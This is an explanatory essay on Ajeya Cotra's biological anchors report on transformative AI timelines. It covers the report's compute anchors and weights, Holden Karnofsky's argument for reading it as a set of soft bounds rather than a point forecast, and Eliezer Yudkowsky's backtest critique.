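# Biological anchors as soft bounds on AI timelines rather than point forecasts

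## What the biological anchors report calculates

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Some start from biology. The human brain shows that general intelligence is physically possible, so a forecaster can estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much went into producing it, and then estimate when people will be able to afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors for short. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, shared it as a work in progress, not as the foundation's official view.

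The report's main result is a median date of about 2050. In December 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, argued that such estimates provide almost no information about timing. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that they limit the range of reasonable forecasts without identifying a particular year. To judge between them, readers need to know what the 2050 date refers to and how Cotra calculated it.

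### The question and its units

Bio Anchors tries to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra takes this to mean AI that would make the economy grow about ten times faster, enough to double in roughly four years.

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a machine performs per second. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network performs well. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. The amounts in Bio Anchors differ so widely that they are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which cost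 around $1 million. Cotra treats it as the most compute-intensive training run of 2019.

Cotra asks in which year some AI project could afford the compute to train a transformative model, which is a narrower question than when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the report, defines a transformative model as a single AI model whose many running copies would together have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution.

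### Four inputs and one comparison

The calculation has four inputs. The first is the 2020 compute requirement, which is the FLOP needed to train TAI if researchers had only the methods and ideas available in 2020 and a few years to make them work. The second is algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement over time because better methods get the same result from fewer operations. Cotra assumes the requirement halves every two to three years.

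The other two inputs are the price of compute and the most that anyone would spend on a single training run. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and Cotra assumes the price halves every two and a half years. She puts maximum spending at $1 billion in 2025, doubling every two years after that. In her model, the price levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude, spending cannot exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and each anchor has its own ceiling on algorithmic gains.

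Multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar gives the physical compute that a project can buy in a given year. Multiplying again by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 gives effective compute, which is what the purchase is worth in terms of 2020 methods. A transformative model is affordable in year Y if

2020 compute requirement ≤ efficiency gain in Y × FLOP per dollar in Y × dollars in Y.

For any one anchor, the right-hand side is a single number each year. The left-hand side is a probability distribution, because Cotra is unsure of the compute requirement by many orders of magnitude. The probability that the compute is affordable by year Y is the share of that distribution below the right-hand side. This probability rises over time because the right-hand side grows.

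### From biology to a training requirement

Most of the report is about the first input, the amount of compute it would take to train TAI. Cotra uses six biological quantities, called anchors, to guess this amount.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person needs about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. The product is 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what AlphaStar used. She then raises the central estimate by three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP, partly because existing AI models need more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which Cotra equates to about a hundred human lifetimes of experience.

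The evolution anchor, the highest estimate, is the guess that training transformative AI would take as much computation as all animal brains performed over evolutionary history, about 10^41 FLOP.

Three neural-network anchors lie between these two, and they carry most of the weight. Here the brain fixes the size of the AI model and leaves the length of its training open. Cotra supposes a model that runs on about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain. (A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second.) If it resembled the networks of 2020 in other respects, such a model would have around 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. To get from size to training compute she uses

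training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the running compute per subjective second and P the number of parameters. K and α come from scaling laws, which are regularities in how much data earlier networks needed as they grew. Cotra's central value for α is about 0.8, so K × P^α, the number of data points, rises almost in step with the size of the model. H is the effective horizon length: how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

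Cotra applies the formula to a modest case, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She guesses that it would need a brain between a bee's and a mouse's in size, say 3 × 10^9 parameters running on 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. A person needs some hours of play to learn a game well, and she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K at 1,700, the scaling law gives about 65 billion hour-long data points. The total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices, and she thinks this cost is enough to explain why nobody had done it yet.

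H is Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. She considers everything from one second to several years plausible, a range of more than seven orders of magnitude, and the answer varies in proportion to H. One argument for short horizons is that much useful work comes in small pieces. A model that handles customer calls mostly has to produce sensible English, and a few words are enough to show whether it does. Human feedback can also reward a good early step without waiting for its distant results. The argument for long horizons assumes that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Natural selection shaped that ability over many generations, and it may take months or years of experience to see which of two models is the better learner. Cotra splits the range into short, medium and long, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year.

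The genome anchor keeps the brain's running compute and the long horizon but reduces the parameter count to the number of bytes in the human genome, 7.5 × 10^8. The argument is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might manage something similar. Cotra doubts that they could do so soon, because such a network would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, while networks in 2020 performed between one and a hundred.

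### The anchors and their weights

Before combining the six distributions, Cotra trims the low end of each. If 10^23 FLOP were enough for TAI, some company would presumably have built it already, so she sets the probability of any requirement below that level to about zero. She also discounts values between 10^23 and 10^27, by less as the requirement rises. The trim removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10^28, but leaves the evolution anchor almost unchanged.

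She then gives each anchor a weight, her probability that the true minimum is distributed roughly as that anchor would predict.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Central 2020 compute requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^27 (10^28 after trimming) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model, horizon around 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
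| Genome | Brain-scale running compute, genome-scale parameter count, horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model, horizon around nine hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model, horizon around one year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the six | Requirement above anything the anchors predict | no figure | 10% |

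The last row covers the possibility that even an evolution-sized training run would fail with 2020 methods. Cotra cannot say how much more compute would then be needed, or whether any amount would be enough. When estimating dates, she assumes that in this case TAI would not arrive before 2100.

Cotra applies the weights to whole distributions, each several orders of magnitude wide, rather than to their central figures. Averaging the central figures would give roughly 10^40 FLOP, because the evolution anchor's figure is far larger than the others. In Cotra's mixture, the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors together hold 35% of the probability and the medium-horizon anchor adds another 30%, so the median falls somewhere near the medium-horizon figure.

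Some widely read accounts give different numbers from the report. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP and lists five anchors, where the report has about 10^41 and six. The evolution figure matters most to any argument about upper limits, and the retrospective's is four orders of magnitude too high. Alexander's 2022 summary, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gets the evolution figure and the count right, but it puts the three neural-network anchors at 10^30, 10^33 and 10^36, one to two orders of magnitude below Cotra's medians. Its lifetime figure of 10^24 is the raw brain total before her adjustment. Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short and long horizons.

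### From a requirement to a year

If the 2020 compute requirement were known to be exactly 10^33 FLOP, a little below the genome anchor, the training run would cost $10^16 (ten quadrillion dollars) at 2020 prices. Astral Codex Ten remarks that this is far more money than exists. From there, Cotra's trends apply, with algorithmic progress halving the compute requirement every two and a half years.

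| Year | FLOP required with that year's methods | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2030 | 6 × 10^31 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $6 billion | 9 × 10^27 |
| 2035 | 1.6 × 10^31 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2040 | 3.9 × 10^30 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10^30 |

In 2025 the requirement exceeds the budget by a factor of about 600,000. The three trends combined shrink that gap by a factor of nearly two and a half each year, so the budget meets the requirement just before 2040. At that pace, an extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays that date by only about two and a half years. This is why Cotra can be unsure of the requirement by a factor of a trillion and still get a distribution of dates that fits largely within a century. The pace slows once spending reaches its ceiling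 in the early 2040s, and slows further as the other trends flatten later, so each further order of magnitude then adds a longer delay.

Bio Anchors does this for the entire distribution of requirements and gets a probability of about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is later than in the worked example because the middle of the distribution is above 10^33 FLOP, the ceilings delay meeting the larger requirements, and the last row of the table adds no probability before 2100. Cotra rounds the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she has.

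She also ran the calculation with more conservative and more aggressive inputs, which changed the probabilities for early dates a great deal. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her best guess for 2036 as 18%, with 2% on the conservative settings and 45% on the aggressive ones. For 2100, her best guess is 80%, with 60% on the conservative settings and 90% on the aggressive ones.

### Affordable compute and the arrival of TAI

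All of these are probabilities that enough compute is affordable, not that TAI exists. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra says the model is "not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI". It estimates when some project could pay for a large enough training run using contemporary machine-learning methods, if algorithms, prices and spending continue on a business-as-usual path.

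In the worked example, $181 billion could buy about 4 × 10^30 FLOP around 2040, but TAI might not arrive that year. It could come later if the buyer lacked the data or training environments, or had not finished testing. Another group might also have found a cheaper route and built TAI earlier, for instance in 2034. If the training run did not work, the point where the two lines cross would have no particular significance.

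Summaries often skip this step. Epoch AI carefully explains the distinction but then labels the columns of its results table as the probability of TAI before 2030, 2050 and 2100. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra found a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031. The shorthand has some basis, because Cotra ultimately takes her median as a rough central estimate for TAI as well. But she bases that reading on a judgement about how far errors in the two directions offset each other, which is not part of the calculation above.

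## Karnofsky's case for bounding instead of pinpointing

Karnofsky argued for treating Bio Anchors as a source of bounds in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, published in November 2021, the month before Yudkowsky's critique. He wrote the essay for sceptics and agreed with most of the specific weaknesses they had found in the report. He thought these weaknesses rule out using the report to name a year, but that it can still help show which probabilities would be hard to defend. He didn't consider this interpretation new and thought Cotra would mostly agree with it.

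### What he concedes

Karnofsky thinks developers will almost certainly not reach TAI through the single, brute-force "master run" that Bio Anchors models. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and bring in money, attention and data on how people work with AI. The systems would then become less narrow, through better designs as well as bigger training runs, until some combination of them could automate enough of science and technology to transform the world.

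He also doubts that compute is the only major obstacle. A developer has to hire researchers, run experiments and find a way to let a model attempt the key task a huge number of times, which may be prohibitively difficult for some tasks.

Known factors outside the model could also make TAI arrive much earlier or much later than the report implies. Some tasks may be impossible to learn by trial and error, however much training is done, in which case TAI could take far longer. Or a breakthrough in algorithm design, perhaps borrowed from neuroscience, could produce human-like abilities without the massive training whose cost Cotra estimates.

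Karnofsky contrasts Bio Anchors with climate models. As he understands them, climate modellers take every major factor that could raise or lower the temperature, make a best guess about each, and combine the guesses into a forecast. The forecast is uncertain, but it estimates the temperature itself. He calls this pinpointing. Bio Anchors omits identifiable factors that will almost certainly matter, so its median is not a best guess in the same sense. Wider error bars around 2050 would not solve this problem if they covered only Cotra's uncertainty about her inputs, such as the horizon length, and not the factors she left out.

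Karnofsky's earlier summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI: the "biological anchors" method in a nutshell*, distinguishes less sharply between bounding and pinpointing. It describes the method as the best one available for a "best guess estimate" of the date. This is consistent with his later description only if the report's output is a starting point that a forecaster then adjusts for everything the model omits. In his own adjustment, Karnofsky thought the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, but he preferred to err on the cautious side and ended up with dates close to Cotra's.

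### What a bound can apply to

A bound could apply to the compute that TAI needs, to the date when that compute becomes affordable, or to the probability that TAI exists by a given date. People easily move from one kind of bound to another, but each inference requires an extra premise.

If a forecaster is confident that 10^38 FLOP would be enough to train TAI with 2020 methods, she has an upper limit on the compute required. To get the latest date by which that compute would be affordable, she has to add Cotra's trends in prices, spending and algorithms. To get a probability that TAI exists by then, she also has to judge whether anyone would have the data, the training environments and the skill to use the compute. At this last step, the upper limit on compute, or on the date, becomes a lower limit on the probability.

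Karnofsky's ranges are limits on probability. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, published in December 2021, he also describes the method as giving something of a "soft upper bound" on timelines, meaning a date by which TAI will probably have arrived. Yudkowsky wrote his critique partly as a dialogue, and the character who represents Open Philanthropy applies the same phrase to the amount of compute rather than to timelines.

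The bounding argument works even if nobody carries out the brute-force training run. It requires only that such a run would probably succeed, because brute force would then be a fallback if researchers found nothing more efficient. Karnofsky does not think the exact design of the GPT models would produce TAI at any scale, but he considers something not far from it a strong contender. Yudkowsky had called the corresponding assumption tentative and probably false, whereas Karnofsky calls his slightly modified version "tentative and probably true".

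### The three judgements

The November essay gives Karnofsky's probability of TAI by each of three dates, along with the range of other people's estimates he could sympathise with. He would have a hard time understanding the reasoning behind an estimate outside that range.

| TAI by | His estimate | Lowest he could sympathise with | Highest he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% | 50% |
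| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three | 90% |

The case for 2060 depends most directly on compute. According to Karnofsky, Bio Anchors implies that developers will by then be able to afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing, which he describes as "swimming in compute".

Cotra's trends roughly support his claim. If spending stays at its 2040 level of $181 billion while prices and algorithms keep improving at the same pace, a project in 2060 could buy about 8 × 10^37 FLOP in 2020 terms. That is close to the long-horizon anchor's central figure of 10^38 and far above the figures for the short and medium horizons. Her ceilings on algorithmic gains would lower this total, which is already too small for the evolution anchor.

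Compute is part of why Karnofsky would be puzzled by a probability below 25%. Researchers would also have had about 40 years to improve algorithms, collect data and work on whatever else was holding AI back. About the same amount of time separated his essay from the release of the Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. He would also question a probability above 75%, because TAI did not feel close in 2021 and that is a lot of confidence to have about an event four decades away.

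Karnofsky would be "significantly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2100. He writes that developers will by then be able to afford even the compute of the evolution anchor, which is enough to repeat the work of natural selection. They would also have had 80 years to deal with the other obstacles, which is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he was writing.

Karnofsky states the claim about evolution too strongly here. His earlier summary gives the evolution anchor only about a 50% chance of leading to TAI by 2100, so even on Cotra's central assumptions, developers may not be able to afford that much compute this century. But his estimate doesn't depend on that case, because Bio Anchors puts most of its weight on smaller compute requirements. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a 2022 response to critics, Karnofsky cites a version of Cotra's calculation with much slower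 hardware progress, in which prices halve only every three and a half years and hardware efficiency can improve by at most four orders of magnitude. Combined with other cautious assumptions, this still gives a 50% chance of TAI by 2100.

Karnofsky had several reasons for putting the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. In some of Cotra's scenarios, the necessary compute is affordable by then. He also knew AI researchers who thought the giant training runs in her report were unnecessary. And he suspected that the report understated the effect of the investment boom, in which profitable applications could fund better algorithms and hardware, making more applications profitable.

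His upper limit of 50% reflects how many uncertain things would have to go right. If long-horizon tasks turn out to matter, compute is a serious obstacle. In the worked example above, a project in 2035 can afford roughly 10^31 FLOP in 2020 terms, which matches the central figure for the short-horizon anchor but is almost ten million times too small for the long-horizon one. Even with plenty of compute, 15 years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments. A completely different approach to AI could avoid both problems, but he saw no particular reason to expect one so soon.

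### The adjustment for burden of proof

Karnofsky says he would be at least "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate this degree of surprise into a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowers it to 50% because he thinks forecasts of TAI face a burden of proof that is "significant though not overwhelming".

He explains the idea in another essay from the same series, *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* When a claim sounds too wild to believe, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem unlikely. A founder who expects her startup to be the next Google has to explain how it differs from the many startups whose founders expected the same. The simple view gives a starting probability, which specific evidence then has to change.

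Tom Davidson's report on "semi-informative priors", also written for Open Philanthropy, offers one such starting point for TAI. Davidson imagines someone who knows how long people have been trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they have invested, and that they have not succeeded, but knows nothing else about the field. The method extends an old puzzle about estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow when all you know is that it has risen every day so far. The field dates from 1956, so the coming decades could hold a large share of all the effort ever made. That makes success in those decades more likely than it would be after thousands of years of failed attempts. Davidson's best guesses for the probability of AGI are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

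Karnofsky also considers a more skeptical prior based on the length of human history. If there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, the prior chance that this one is the most important is at most one in a thousand. He replies that the present is unusual even apart from AI, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He admits that this still leaves a burden of proof. The claim that this century is the most important is also much stronger than a forecast of TAI, since it concerns what TAI would lead to.

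Karnofsky's discount of 10 to 15 points is a judgement that doesn't follow from any of these starting points. A forecaster who shared all his other views could reasonably choose a different discount.

His central estimates do not come from Bio Anchors alone either. He had published the same three figures that September in *AI Timelines*, as his overall conclusion from several reports and a survey of AI researchers. The survey implied about 20% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100, very close to his own figures. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* checks his figures by fitting probability curves to the survey, Bio Anchors and Davidson's report. The curves give between 11% and 42% by 2060, all below his 50%. The reviewers still thought his figure reasonable, partly because their curves were less accurate in the middle of the century, but they asked him to explain how much weight he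 gave each source.

### The ranges as limits on a curve

A forecast of this kind amounts to a curve. Let F(t) be the probability that TAI has arrived by year t. The curve can rise or stay level as t increases, but it can never fall. Karnofsky's ranges then say that a defensible curve satisfies

0.10 ≤ F(2036) ≤ 0.50,
0.25 ≤ F(2060) ≤ 0.75,
1/3 ≤ F(2100) ≤ 0.90.

Under these limits, the median, which is the year in which F reaches 0.5, can be as early as 2036. It can also fall after 2100 or never come at all, because F(2100) may be as low as one third. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, Karnofsky finds it "pretty hard to see" how the most reasonable use of Bio Anchors could give a median after 2100. His ranges still include later medians to make room for people who doubt the framework.

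His three central figures are also consistent with more than one probability distribution. Epoch AI built one from them with a median of 2060, and it does not reach 90% until 2241.

A forecaster who gives TAI a 10% chance by 2100 is far below Karnofsky's minimum of one third for that year. Her probability for 2060 is at most 10%, which is also below his minimum of 25%. She could meet his minimum for 2036 only by putting her entire 10% before that year and none in the 64 years after it. To defend her view, she could argue that machines will never learn certain essential tasks by trial and error and that nobody will find another way to teach them. That might be true, but she would have to be about 90% sure that some obstacle of this kind will prevent TAI for the rest of the century.

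A forecaster who gives TAI an 80% chance by 2036 is 30 points above Karnofsky's maximum for that year. Because a cumulative probability cannot fall over time, he also exceeds the 75% maximum for 2060. He could still meet the limit for 2100 if he leaves at least a 10% chance that TAI comes later or never. Plentiful compute in 2060 doesn't count against his forecast, but Karnofsky would ask why he is so sure that the algorithms, data and training environments will all be ready within 15 years.

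Forecasters have taken positions outside the ranges on both sides. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%, which is lower than Karnofsky's minimum for 2036 even though it covers seven more years. Part of the gap may come from their very demanding definition of "transformative."

On the other side, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented on the essay the day after it appeared. He wrote that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought about a "point of no return" by 2036, with TAI following within five years of it. He argued that any one of several routes could lead to that point, so the sceptic needs many uncertain things to go right. Karnofsky replied that people could have listed many possible routes in 1970 or 1990 too. He agreed that it mattered that AI models were approaching the size of the brain, but he did not think the evidence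 justified a probability above 50%, because GPT-3 had been out for more than a year and nobody seemed to have got it to do economically relevant work in much the way a person would.

In January 2022 Karnofsky added a list of observations that would shorten his timelines to 15 years or less. One was a successful training run in which the key rewards came only once every 100,000 steps or more. Another was a digital assistant that could handle multi-step tasks about as reliably as a human assistant, with a trend that pointed towards AI doing the work of top scientists.

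Kokotajlo also mentioned that he got his dates from Cotra's model, with different weights on the anchors, which affects how to read the upper limits. Karnofsky used Bio Anchors both to rule out very long timelines and to limit confidence in early dates, though people sometimes mention only the first when they summarise the bounding view. The discussion has since moved towards early dates, and in 2026 Astral Codex Ten described it as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

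The lower limits for 2060 and 2100 come largely from the compute projections. The projections also give some support to the upper limit for 2036, but only if long horizons matter, and forecasters disagree about that. Karnofsky knew several people who had used the report to reach medians of 15 years or less, which puts their probabilities for 2036 at or above his maximum.

In passages quoted in the red-teaming review, Cotra treats the whole range between her conservative and aggressive results as potentially defensible. Her minimum probability is therefore lower than Karnofsky's for 2036 (2% versus 10%) but higher for 2100 (60% versus one third).

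### Whom the method should move

In the December reply, Karnofsky describes Bio Anchors as a tool for moving people from wherever they would naively start. He had in mind the ordinary intuition that TAI is nowhere close and can be ignored, and perhaps also estimates like Davidson's. Davidson's best guesses of 8%, 13% and 20% are all below the minimums in Karnofsky's ranges. Someone who started with those guesses and accepted Karnofsky's argument would have to raise their probability from 13% to at least 25% for 2060, and from 20% to at least a third for 2100.

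A shift of that size was enough for his purpose. In the November essay he says he cares most about how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history. That depends little on whether the median is 2050 or 2065, but heavily on whether the chance of TAI this century is 2% or 60%. A commenter on the December reply added that the burden of proof may be reversed when deciding what to do. People who prepare for an early date lose relatively little if TAI comes late, while assuming a late date may leave no time to prepare if it comes early.

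Karnofsky thought Bio Anchors could clarify, and sometimes weaken, arguments for short timelines that themselves rely on biology, such as the idea that TAI will follow as soon as a computer matches the brain's processing speed. But if someone expects TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biological anchors, he did not think the report gives "an affirmative argument that you should change your mind". He would mostly argue that such a person lacked strong positive arguments and had a burden of proof to meet. Yudkowsky expected TAI sooner than either Karnofsky or Cotra, for reasons of his own, so by Karnofsky's account the report could not be expected to persuade him.

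## What Cotra said her estimate does and does not bound

Karnofsky thought Cotra would mostly agree with his bounding interpretation, and he quotes her report at length in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* to show it. The quotations partly support him, because Cotra argues that her probabilities should be too low, which would make her median date too late. But she also gives reasons why they might be too high, and she ends up treating the result as a central estimate that isn't biased in either direction.

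### Why the probabilities should be too low

Cotra's calculation covers only one route to TAI, training a single transformative model, which she calls the "big model path". In May 2021 she said on the AXRP podcast that such a model would have to be general-purpose, though not necessarily full-blown AGI.

TAI could also arrive in other ways. Many separate technologies might transform the economy together, or researchers might develop a kind of AI that owes little to modern machine learning. Cotra thinks her median is useful even in these cases. By the time the big model is affordable, she argues, somebody could plausibly have developed TAI "through that route or any cheaper route". TAI arrives when the first route succeeds, and the first success can't come later than the success of any particular route. So for every year Y,

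P(TAI by Y) ≥ P(the big model path has succeeded by Y).

If affordability is a good guide to success, the model's probabilities "should be underestimates".

Cotra says this argument holds only if the big model path is possible and she is right about the probability that it is attainable in each year. She bases the first condition on the theoretical feasibility of local search, which means improving a program through many small changes. The argument also assumes that somebody will succeed with the big model soon after it becomes affordable, which Cotra calls only "plausible". If success usually lags several years behind affordability, the model's probabilities could be too high even though the inequality holds.

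### From an underestimate to a central estimate

Cotra thinks the calculation is distorted in several ways, many of which push its probabilities up. After allowing for them, she finds it "fairly unclear" whether the probabilities are underestimates. Karnofsky says one of these distortions resembles his own discount for burden of proof.

She also assumes that each anchor covers a broad range of unknown ways to build TAI at about the same level of difficulty. The design she describes for each anchor is only an illustration, and it often needs several things to go right at once. Under this assumption, an anchor can still hold if its example design fails. Her numbers therefore already include some of the alternative routes, so a reader who raises the probabilities to allow for unknown routes may be counting them twice.

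The corrections can cancel out, as an example with some invented figures shows. The model gives a 50% chance that the compute is affordable by 2052. If there is also an independent 20% chance that someone finds a cheaper route by then, the chance of TAI by 2052 rises to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. Now suppose that affordable compute leads to TAI by 2052 only 75% of the time, because a lack of data or slow testing delays projects. The big model path then contributes 37.5%, and the combined chance is 1 − 0.625 × 0.8, or 50% again. The model's 50% would be too high if the delays were longer, and too low if a cheaper route were more likely.

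Cotra makes this adjustment by judgement. She concludes that her probabilities are most reasonably read as a "rough central estimate" of when people will develop TAI, neither particularly conservative nor aggressive. She admits that she is "mentally running together" many considerations, which a more principled and transparent analysis would handle separately. A reader who disagrees with her about the step from affordable compute to TAI therefore has no single number to change.

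Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers disagreed. They were still fairly confident that her probabilities were at the low end, partly because they gave more weight to the smaller anchors and found the argument about cheaper routes more convincing. Cotra says her report grew out of discussions with technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but asks readers not to assume it represents the views of either.

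### A soft upper bound or a median

In Karnofsky's summary, Cotra sees her median as "structurally likely to be overly conservative (a soft upper bound)" but adjusts in the opposite direction for other reasons, including burden of proof. The wording is his, but he refers readers to two sections of her report for more on soft bounds.

The same date can't be both a forecaster's median for an event and her soft upper bound on it. If 2052 is Cotra's median for TAI, she thinks TAI is as likely to come after 2052 as before it. If 2052 is her soft upper bound, she thinks the probability of TAI by then is clearly above 50%.

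The same date can be both a median and a soft upper bound if it refers to two different events. In Cotra's model, 2052 is the median date for affordable compute. It is also a soft upper bound on the arrival of TAI for someone who accepts the argument about cheaper routes and sees no serious distortions. If that person then allows for enough distortion to bring her probability of TAI by 2052 back down to 50%, the date becomes her median for TAI and is no longer a bound. Karnofsky's sentence makes sense if it describes these steps in order, with Cotra's "rough central estimate" as the result of the last one.

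Cotra therefore has to judge that the factors she left out roughly balance to call the estimate central, whereas Karnofsky needs only to judge that they are not large enough to make a probability outside his ranges reasonable. He says he also discounts more than she does for burden of proof.

Other people have often taken the central estimate as a forecast. In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 seemed to centre on Cotra's estimate, which put the median for AGI 30 years away. It is fair to call 2050 her median, since she accepted it as a rough central date for TAI, but less fair to call it a median for AGI, because her transformative model need not be AGI, or to treat a work in progress as the foundation's position. According to Astral Codex Ten, her own forecast moved to 2040 in 2022, and Scott Alexander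 guesses there that it has since moved even earlier.

### Too high at first and too low later

A central estimate can still be predictably too high for some years and too low for others. Cotra expected her model to overstate the probability of TAI in the very near term, such as 2025, because a few years is not long to collect data, test a model and comply with regulations. She expected it to understate the probability in the long term, such as 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path to TAI by then.

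Let G(t) be the model's probability that the compute is affordable by year t, and F(t) the probability that TAI has arrived by then. Cotra expects F to be below G around 2025 and above it around 2075. If both curves are smooth, they cross somewhere between those years, and near that point G needs little correction as an estimate of F. She doesn't say that they cross in 2050, the midpoint of her two examples.

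If she is right, F is steeper than G. A forecaster who accepts her reasoning and keeps her median should have a narrower range of dates than the model gives, with less probability in the first few years and more by late in the century.

In the near term, G is an upper limit on the probability of TAI, because a project needs time to turn affordable compute into a working system. In the long term, it is a lower limit, because other routes to TAI have had time to appear. Karnofsky's ranges rely on the compute projections in much the same way. He and Cotra differ more about how to read the middle of the curve than about its ends.

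One source of the long-term understatement is that Cotra's model allows no TAI before 2100 in the 10% of cases where the requirement is above all the anchors. If researchers found a different path by 2075, some of that 10% would belong before 2100, and her figure of almost 80% by 2100 would be too low.

### The backtest challenge

All of these readings assume that TAI has a definite compute requirement that falls at a fairly steady rate as methods improve. Yudkowsky (2021) tested this assumption against the past in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. If the compute needed for a given task halves every two to three years, older methods should be able to do the same task with correspondingly more compute.

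Yudkowsky's first example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that uses the Transformer, a design from 2017. On Cotra's assumptions, the compute needed to match a given result halves roughly every two years. Yudkowsky argued that researchers should therefore be able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, using an older type of network and no other techniques invented after 2017.

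The other example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached professional strength at Go in 2015. That was about nine years after 2006, or three or four halvings of the compute required, so the methods of 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky extended the argument to AI in general. If methods had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, techniques from before deep learning should be able to reproduce any achievement of 2021 with around 50 times the compute.

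Yudkowsky found this hard to believe, because researchers in 2006 had no standard way to turn much more compute into better results. Wider neural networks didn't help much at the time, and deeper ones didn't work. He points to the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to make the most accurate predictions from a large public dataset. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. Training one larger model instead, as a modern researcher might suggest, would not have worked as well with the methods of the time.

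In the dialogue, the Open Philanthropy character denies that the model implies any of this and insists that it does "a great job of retrodicting past reality". Yudkowsky invented that answer, and in the comments Daniel Kokotajlo asked for a real one. He guessed Cotra would say that the halving time is an average and that progress on some tasks has been much faster. Kokotajlo thought that occasional breakthroughs made the overall rate faster than one halving every two and a half years, but also made it very hard to predict.

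### Technical difficulty in year Y

Cotra replied to Kokotajlo by explaining what she means by a compute requirement in a given year. She wanted a definition that allows for the time it takes to turn compute into a solution, while keeping the idea that the compute a task needs falls over time.

Cotra first defines the technical difficulty of a task T in year Y. She supposes that a fairly large team of good researchers, about the size of AlphaGo's, begins a dedicated project in year Y to solve T within a few years, perhaps two to five. The team has D dollars to spend on anything money can readily buy, such as compute, data and low-skilled labour. D can be more money than exists in the world, and the team can buy unlimited amounts at that year's prices. A quadrillion dollars in 2020 would count as buying 10^32 FLOP, even though nobody had the computers to supply it. The technical difficulty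 of T in year Y is the value of D for the best plan the team could come up with, and the year-Y compute requirement is the amount of compute the team would buy under that plan.

Cotra called this definition convoluted and said it was the best she could do after thinking about it for around ten hours. It changes the backtest because Yudkowsky holds the techniques fixed, whereas the team in Cotra's definition starts with the techniques of year Y and has several years to invent more. A team that started in 2017 might have come up with many of the ideas behind GPT-2 on its own. A team that started in 2006 with a nearly unlimited budget might have discovered early that deep networks could work. Old methods may therefore need much less extra compute under her definition than under his.

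Her definition is hard to test. Nobody has given such a team such a budget, so an estimate for a past year depends on guessing what the team would have discovered.

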